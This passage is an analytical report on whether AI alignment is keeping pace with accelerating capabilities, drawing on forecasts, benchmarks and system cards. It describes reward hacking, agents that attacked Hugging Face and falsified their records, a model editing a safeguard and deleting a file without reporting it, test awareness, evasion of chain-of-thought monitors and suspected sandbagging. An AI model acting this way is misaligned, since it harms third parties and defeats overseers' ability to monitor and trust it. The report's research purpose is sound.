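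Part of the gap exists because METR measures the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam calculates that predictions based on benchmark scores are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those predictions implied.

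This is a serious challenge to anyone who uses benchmarks to predict when AI will do research by itself. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding, which is about how fast models are improving on well-specified tasks, not how well they handle messy ones. An AI assistant can also speed up research while failing often, as long as people notice its mistakes and can easily try again. The slow growth of OpenAI's horizon is harder to interpret. Researchers may give models vaguer and more ambitious work as they improve, which would hide some of the improvement. The slow growth could also mean that faster progress on benchmarks has carried over poorly to real research.

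Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR points out that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is one reason METR thinks the AECI may understate the acceleration.

In the spring, Todd looked for signs of acceleration in market data. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. Most of the increase came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the average growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had. Todd also noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after historically falling about 30% a year. He would expect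 this if algorithms were improving quickly relative to chip supply, but a surge in demand for coding agents could have the same effect.

### What forecasters expect

Many specialists had expected less acceleration than METR found. According to thezvi, METR's own team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had predicted that AI progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and calls the assessment a big update towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within one to two years. Thezvi had already expected something similar and changed its view only slightly.

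The main forecasts concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | By mid-2027 |
| Todd | Near-full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Greenblatt, after METR's assessment | Superintelligence | Much more likely than before within one to two years |
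| Shlegeris, after METR's assessment | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |

Clark made his forecast, as reported by Futunn, six months before METR's assessment. If he used the term as he and Favaro did in June, he meant a fully autonomous process, a much higher bar than the assistance METR observed. OpenAI's date is a goal, so it has no probability attached. The company has said it wants an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

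Todd's two dates come from extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. The last part of such a trend may be the hardest, because the remaining tasks are the ones AI has found most difficult. In the spring, Todd had expected AGI (AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas) and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if progress accelerated.

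The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In that scenario, AI research reaches the speed that METR found only in early 2027, which would put Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario. Naam objects that the original forecast overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A lab could match the scenario's research speed and still be far behind it on autonomy, because AI that assists many researchers can speed up research as much as AI that replaces a few.

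The group has since updated its forecasts. In its default model, as Todd described it in the spring, an intelligence explosion starts about two years after AI first makes progress 1.2 times as fast. If AI reached that point in spring 2026, the explosion would begin around spring 2028. METR's much higher figure, only half a year after spring 2026, suggests that either events are moving faster than the model predicts or the estimate of 1.2 was too low.

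Expectations were more cautious in 2025. That year, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* introduced a pilot study with experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The paper said AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade if trends at the time continued.

The fast and slow views differ most over what happens to the doubled pace. If Anthropic returned to its old pace tomorrow, the next two years would bring two years' worth of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If it stayed at twice that pace, they would bring four years' worth. If the pace doubled every year, they would bring almost nine, more than half of it in the second year.

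The pace can keep rising if AI takes over more of the research, including decisions about which problems to pursue and when to abandon an approach. Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's new forecasts are hard to justify without assuming something like this. Forecasters often support the assumption with time horizons, reasoning that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's article replied that this does not hold for people, since a junior programmer who completes tasks of several weeks with little supervision is still not as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years.

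If AI remains much better at well-specified tasks than at open-ended ones, people will still have to make the decisions it cannot, and their time will increasingly limit the pace. Anthropic's doubling would then be the kind of growth spurt Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which very fast progress eventually levels off. METR's assessment does not show which outcome is more likely, because its measurements cover the tasks on which both sides agree that AI is improving quickly.

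## What it means for alignment to fall behind

Faster AI development would be less worrying if developers got better at aligning their models just as quickly. Many researchers doubt that they will, but people who say alignment is "falling behind" do not all mean the same thing.

### Three meanings of the gap

The alignment gap is the difference between the assurance that a system's capability calls for, *R*, and the assurance people actually have, *A*:

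gap = *R* − *A*.

Assurance is well-founded confidence that a system does what its developers and users intend. A perfectly aligned model could still lack sufficient assurance if nobody has evidence that it is aligned. The assurance required depends on how people use the model. An agent that can change a bank's software needs much more assurance than the same model drafting emails.

"Alignment is falling behind" can mean any of these:

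- Alignment research advances more slowly than capability research.
- The assurance people have falls short of what current systems require.
- Each generation of models leaves less time for safety work than the last.

Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose, on an invented scale, that this year's best model requires 20 units of assurance and its developer has 50. Next year's model requires 40 and the developer has 55. Alignment research has advanced more slowly than the requirement, but there is no shortfall. If the requirement rises from 60 to 65 while assurance rises from 30 to 45, alignment is catching up, but assurance is still well short of what either model requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes how a widening gap between AI's capability and people's ability to control it may stay within an acceptable margin for some time, and how a constant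 gap may already be too large.

Alignment work doesn't necessarily fall behind when there is less time between models. A team that needs six months to check each model can still finish if new models arrive every eight months instead of every twelve. Slowing down also doesn't necessarily remove a shortfall, because the developer may still be running a model whose alignment nobody has established.

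### How a backlog builds up

Suppose that safety work takes six months for each generation and that one team does it, one model at a time. These numbers are illustrative:

| Time between generations | Effect of each generation | Backlog after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months to spare | None |
| 6 months | No time to spare | None |
| 3 months | 3 months of work left over | 24 months of work |

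If a new model arrives every three months, the team finishes its work on the second model after a year, just as the fifth arrives. The developer must then delay the new model, use it without the full checks, or find a way to do the checks faster. A larger team speeds up only the work that people can divide, so it doesn't shorten a trial with real users.

If a developer with 12 months between generations doubled its pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would have six months between them, provided each generation remained an equally large step in capability. If it instead kept its yearly schedule and made each step twice as large, it would still have half as much time for each unit of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore states the problem in terms of capability levels. Faster development leaves researchers less time with the systems at any given level, so they can expect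 to have made less safety progress by the time they reach the next.

The example assumes that every model needs the same amount of new work. If half the work on one model carried over to the next, each later model would take three months, and the backlog would stop growing. If each generation took 20% longer to check than the last, a backlog would appear even with six months between generations.

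### Why alignment progress has no agreed unit

It is much harder to measure how much alignment improves in a month than to count the months. Suppose a safeguard used to stop 99% of attacks and now stops 99.9%. Its success rate has risen by about 1%, while the share of attacks that succeed has fallen tenfold. If a capability score rose by 50% over the same period, alignment improved far more slowly by the first measure and far more quickly by the second.

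Alignment also covers several properties, such as honesty, resistance to misuse and obedience to instructions, and one can improve while another gets worse. A test of any of these properties counts only the failures its designers thought to look for.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a further problem with the safety benchmarks of the time. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the statistical component that explained most of the differences between models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. In the table, 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less safe.

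| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that users prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Expressing confidence that matches accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training | −31% |
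| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 68% on average. Safety benchmarks that track capability make it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing." Anyone who used these benchmarks to compare alignment with capability would partly be measuring capability on both sides.

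These models are now old, so the individual figures may no longer hold. A property can also matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If truthfulness improves with capability, researchers can work on something else. Ren and colleagues advise them to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models improve.

Even a benchmark that measures only misbehaviour can mislead, because it usually reports how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the average harm per incident to get expected harm. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while the average harm triples, expected harm rises by 50% even though the benchmark shows an improvement.

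Later researchers have tried to measure alignment by the effort it takes. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment burden of a risk as the data, computing power or other resource needed to keep that risk below a fixed level. The hypothesis is that the burden *B* grows with a model's size or capability *N* as

*B* = *a* × *N*^α.

A model ten times as large needs about four times the effort if α is 0.6, and about 32 times if α is 1.5. A developer whose safety budget grows in proportion to *N* can keep up as long as α is no higher than one.

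Canale estimates a separate α for each risk, because an average can hide the one that matters. Suppose a small model has a burden of 90 from a risk with an α of 0.5 and a burden of 10 from a risk with an α of 1.5. In a model ten times as large, the total burden rises from 100 to about 600, well within a budget that has grown from 100 to 1,000. In a model 100 times as large, the burden reaches 10,900, but the budget is only 10,000. Someone who studied only the two smaller models would expect alignment to keep getting easier relative to the budget.

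In Canale's first measurements, α was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) for the computing power needed to defend small text classifiers against attacks. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about the model's own dispositions. Both Qwen2.5 values are well below one, although the burden grew more steeply among the larger models. The result for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to classify. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) was quick to remove when the researcher knew the trigger, but at four of the five model sizes it survived safety training that did not target it. Canale, the sole author, used open models with one training method per risk and makes no claim about frontier systems. The backdoor also shows that the measure is limited to known failures,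 since nobody can calculate the effort needed to fix a failure they have not found.

The most useful unit would measure danger directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) counts how many times safety research halves the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In Gan's scenario, the final model is 57 times as dangerous as the permitted limit, so research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all of its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months. Gan based the productivity figure on the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured it.

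*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a simpler ratio for self-improving systems, the gain in quality divided by how far the system has drifted from its starting point. The ratio can reveal a change for the worse, but a system that was misaligned from the start and stayed that way would score very well.

Alignment research and capability research have no common unit of progress, so nobody can show with a single number that alignment research is slower. Researchers can more easily investigate whether assurance falls short, because they can set a standard for one system and one risk and test whether the evidence meets it.

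### The argument that risk grows

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capabilities are accelerating.
2. Alignment work accelerates less.
3. More capable systems need stronger assurance.
4. Developers will build and use such systems before the assurance exists.
5. Therefore, the risk grows.

The concern with relative speed goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons.

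This principle does not by itself imply that anyone should slow AI down. In the same paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks and because people would eventually have to face its dangers anyway. The argument here applies his principle within AI, treating alignment as the protective technology and capability as the dangerous one.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up capability research, and in the other, AI that people can use safely speeds up safety research. Carlsmith expects AI labour to accelerate capabilities massively by default, so he wants developers to direct much of that labour to safety. He also lists two other ways to reduce the risk: better forecasts of how dangerous a new system will be, and restraint in building it. The premise that developers will go ahead without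 enough assurance amounts to a prediction that restraint will fail.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives reasons for the two middle premises in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones. Alignment is hard to quantify, so it is likely to benefit less. He also expects smarter models to work with more abstract concepts and in situations less like their training, where people can be less sure that the models will apply the values they learned. He worries that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". This standard is stricter than keeping pace, since it requires alignment to improve faster than capability.

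The premise about developers' behaviour rests mainly on competition. *Against racing to AGI* argues that rivalry gives developers a reason to put people and AI to work on capabilities instead of safety. But in August 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models because, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its safeguards "must stay ahead" of the risks. This one slowdown does not show what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

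Even if all four premises are true, the size of the risk depends on two further questions. One is how much assurance developers had to begin with. If they started with a wide margin, slower alignment work might not cause a shortfall for years. Pachocki thinks the margin is thin, because no laboratory, in his view, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, though his position gives him access to evidence that outsiders lack.

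*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that sufficient safety measures might still let people control a system they have not aligned. Whether the measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and researchers disagree about whether any would be enough for highly capable systems.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used alignment method and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimated in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that AI has roughly a 50% chance of taking control from humans if developers build it as quickly and easily as they can. He added that no quantitative model supports such a number and that any figure is someone's opinion.

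### Does alignment have to keep pace?

One objection is that capability and alignment research are not really separate. Christiano's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and it made early AI assistants both more useful and better behaved. Pachocki notes that developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning only because capability research produced models that reason in writing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that poor alignment can also hold capability back, since developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for research.

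Most published safety research seems to depend less on the frontier than these examples imply. The LessWrong post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scored safety papers by how much they relied on capable models. Only 6.5% of those from 2023 and 1.9% of those from 2025 needed a frontier model. The share was 7.3% among the most cited quarter of papers, though these counts don't measure how much each paper mattered. A method that helps both capability and alignment also may not help them equally. If a discovery advances capability by two years and alignment by six months, the gap widens even though alignment has progressed.

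Others argue that more capable models will understand instructions and human values better. This would probably reduce mistakes that come from misunderstanding. But a model can know what people value without acting on it, and Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly finds that capability and safety improvements in AI agents are only partly correlated. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than greater capability alone would predict. That is encouraging for alignment research, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on greater capability to make models safe.

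The strongest objection to this argument is that alignment may need to be good enough only once. If researchers found a method that worked for all later models, or built one trustworthy system that could align its successors, they would not have to start again with every generation. Gan's model includes a weaker version of this idea, in which safety knowledge accumulates and helps protect later models. In the backlog example, suppose a lasting solution takes 18 months of work and each new model needs only one month of checks in the meantime. Even with three months between generations, the team could spend two months per generation on the solution and would finish it after nine generations, or 27 months.

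Until then, developers would be using models without the solution. They would also need very strong assurance about the first system they trusted to align the others, because a hidden flaw could pass to every later one. Small errors could also add up. If each system had a 95% chance of passing on its alignment intact, the alignment would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

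## Evidence on whether alignment is keeping pace

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, broke rules far less often than the model before it, but that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is mixed evidence on alignment, which includes being able to tell that a system does what people intend.

### Training for high scores

In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano argued that models misbehave because developers train them by rewarding high scores. He said this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly rather than to stop.

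For example, suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds only 10% of the time. The model gains 1 point for a pass and loses 1 point if the developer catches it cheating. Cheating always earns a pass if nobody notices it.

| Strategy | Chance of being caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 0.1 |
| Clumsy cheating | 60% | −0.2 |
| Well-hidden cheating | 20% | 0.6 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than clumsy cheating, but hidden cheating still earns the most reward. What the model tries during training determines which strategy it learns. Honest work would earn the most only if the developer caught more than 45% of even the best-hidden cheating.

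Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this effect in 2025. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model found signs in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating. However, Christiano's account does not imply that cheating must become more common, because developers may improve at detecting it faster than models improve at hiding it.

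### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had thousands of agents attempt ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions. They had quickly found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get around.

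The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of them small. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, so the incident was partly a failure of containment. It was also a failure of alignment, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A well-aligned agent would not attack another company even if it had the chance. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is some evidence against the idea that each model only pursues a high score for itself.

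The incident is weaker evidence about the models people use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, though Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. METR's account is also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their remit excluded two related events that OpenAI had described elsewhere. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the period METR studied.

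Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, and in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* he describes the harm from such events so far as very small. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he is concerned about what the same kind of failure would lead to with the AI systems of 2028.

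### What changed in the next models

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would do something similar again. It chose the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. It also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests:

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
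| Attempts to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Unwanted outcomes in office software, such as unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

Astra also reported its work more honestly. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention it.

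These improvements are large, and some probably reflect more than practice on the tests. OpenAI wrote the tests with warnings and refusals after it finished training Astra. It penalised cheating during training, but says it did not build training tasks to imitate the planted target. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so their rates don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

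Sol may also be an unusually easy model to improve on. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Part of Astra's progress may therefore have reversed that increase. The gap in office software also narrows under the default settings, which tell the model when to ask for approval, with rates of 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

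Some of Astra's remaining failures were serious. In one simulated task, a user asked it to deploy an emergency change that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the change, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a more worrying pattern when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The Next Web later reported that, in the institute's direct comparison with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra's rate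 could be higher without it being more inclined to attack, though the harm to a victim depends on both.

OpenAI's next two models did not clearly continue the improvement. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem before release, but they also showed that the earlier Astra model's better behaviour did not automatically carry over to its successor.

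OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was the company's first released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which GPT-5.3-Codex had missed in February, but its measured alignment stayed roughly the same as its predecessor's. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

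### Comparisons between developers

Anthropic's models show a similar mixture. Claude Opus 4.7 was much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at obeying instructions not to cheat, but was no less likely to cheat without them. AllThings.How reports that both models tried to cheat in 45% of coding tasks that no model could complete honestly. When the instructions told them not to cheat, the rate was 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

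In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of models from several developers. Its reward-hacking test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent must free up storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

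| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In these figures, as given in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, some of the most capable models cheated least, which is evidence that greater capability does not inevitably bring more cheating. The figures also show that one company's progress is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. If alignment keeps pace at two developers but not at others, users of the others' models are still exposed to the risk.

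Anthropic also rates the overall risk that a model's misalignment will cause serious harm. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often, but it was more capable, so it could do more damage when it did.

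Later ratings have not fallen back. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no new concerning alignment properties. For Opus 5.5, released two months later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". These labels rest on Anthropic's judgment and are too coarse to measure a trend precisely, but they do not support the idea that better behaviour has more than made up for greater capability.

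### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned this possibility, Astra still received 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This suggests that openly expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement, but the models may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

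Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misbehaviour provide little evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

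Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were not real, it would be less dangerous than the results imply. The institute was still investigating this. Models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their scope, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated does not ensure that its actions are safe.

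Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told The Cognitive Revolution podcast that it is increasing "fairly rapidly" with newer models. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the model mentioned tests more often than other recent Anthropic models, but that another of the company's measures suggested the opposite.

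Making tests more realistic could help. For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI replayed real requests from its employees with simulated tools, then asked a model which session was real. The model chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers use a second model to check a reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This helps most when the model's actions alone are ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly on a test, its answers may not show whether it tried and failed or deliberately held back.

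OpenAI tested monitors that could see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but its reasoning was less informative. Monitors that saw both did worse on Astra overall, mainly because its reasoning was shorter and often left out the evidence they needed. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people.

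Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A misaligned model could use this ability to mislead a monitor, though the result is not evidence that Astra is trying to hide anything.

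OpenAI did not know the cause. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, of the kind Baker's team had applied on purpose. It also doubted that a change in architecture was the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the architecture, a "looped" transformer, nevertheless alarmed several outside experts. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

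The loss of visibility weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, so it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers of severe cases would be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a fall of 38% instead of 53%. The monitor's detection rate would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol to explain the whole drop. Tests that score actions directly, such as the one with the planted target, do not have this weakness.

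Monitoring still works in many cases. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require much thought should still leave visible evidence. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor with access to the full record caught almost every attempt. However, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did.

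OpenAI describes the model's underlying alignment as its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion, and the model's less readable reasoning makes it harder to confirm or dismiss.

Researchers are also developing methods that do not depend on what a model writes, such as interpretability, which examines the calculations inside the network. In an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This shows that an audit can uncover a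 planted objective, but one that arose by accident in a far more capable model might be harder to find.

### Why better models can cause more incidents

News of more incidents does not prove that models are becoming less aligned. Taking OpenAI's flags at face value, Sol misbehaved severely in about 0.135% of the coding tasks and Astra in 0.063%. Suppose people give Sol a million tasks a month and later give Astra three million, and that the developer also gets better at noticing problems:

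| | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 3 million |
| Severe cases | About 1,350 | About 1,900 |
| Share that the developer notices | 10% | 50% |
| Known cases | About 135 | About 940 |

Known cases of misbehavior rise sevenfold even though the model misbehaves less than half as often. The actual number of cases also rises, so wider use can make the world less safe even if each model improves on the last.

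Inspection of AI systems became closer in 2026. OpenAI increased the categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11 and extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing cases, along with six reports from the previous six months. Until 2025, METR's list of risk assessments consisted of evaluations of particular models. It now also includes reviews of companies' own risk reports, an attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the Hugging Face investigation.

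Closer inspection cannot explain every case. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the July attack itself, so that case would have become known without any new reporting procedure. Disclosure also depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. METR's investigators acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

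### Effort and plans

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI papers. This is a poor estimate of safety's share of AI research in 2026, because the count uses a broad definition of safety, leaves out unpublished work at companies, and predates the systems discussed here.

Spending is hard to divide because, as with research, some of it serves both purposes. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's tool use takes significant computing power. This is clearly safety spending, but it protects one product and does not necessarily help align the next. A developer could therefore spend much more on safety and still do little research on aligning much more capable systems.

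Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he believed the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to @IT, he also did not see a clear path to one. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. That is a personal estimate. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one.

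Despite the lack of a plan, Irving is fairly optimistic that the alignment problem has a solution, though he imagines someone finding it in 50, 100 or even 1,000 years. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case current methods fail. He puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

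## Whether AI can speed up alignment research as much

If people will have to rely on AI to review other AI, as Christiano expects, they may also have to rely on it to work out how to align other AI. The hope is that the agents that speed up capability research can also speed up alignment research, in which case there would be no particular reason for alignment to fall behind. The argument that risk grows assumes that alignment research won't speed up, or at least not as much.

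### From superalignment to current plans

OpenAI adopted the hopeful plan in 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Sutskever and Leike argued that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Under their plan, people would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves, which would then help align its more capable successors.

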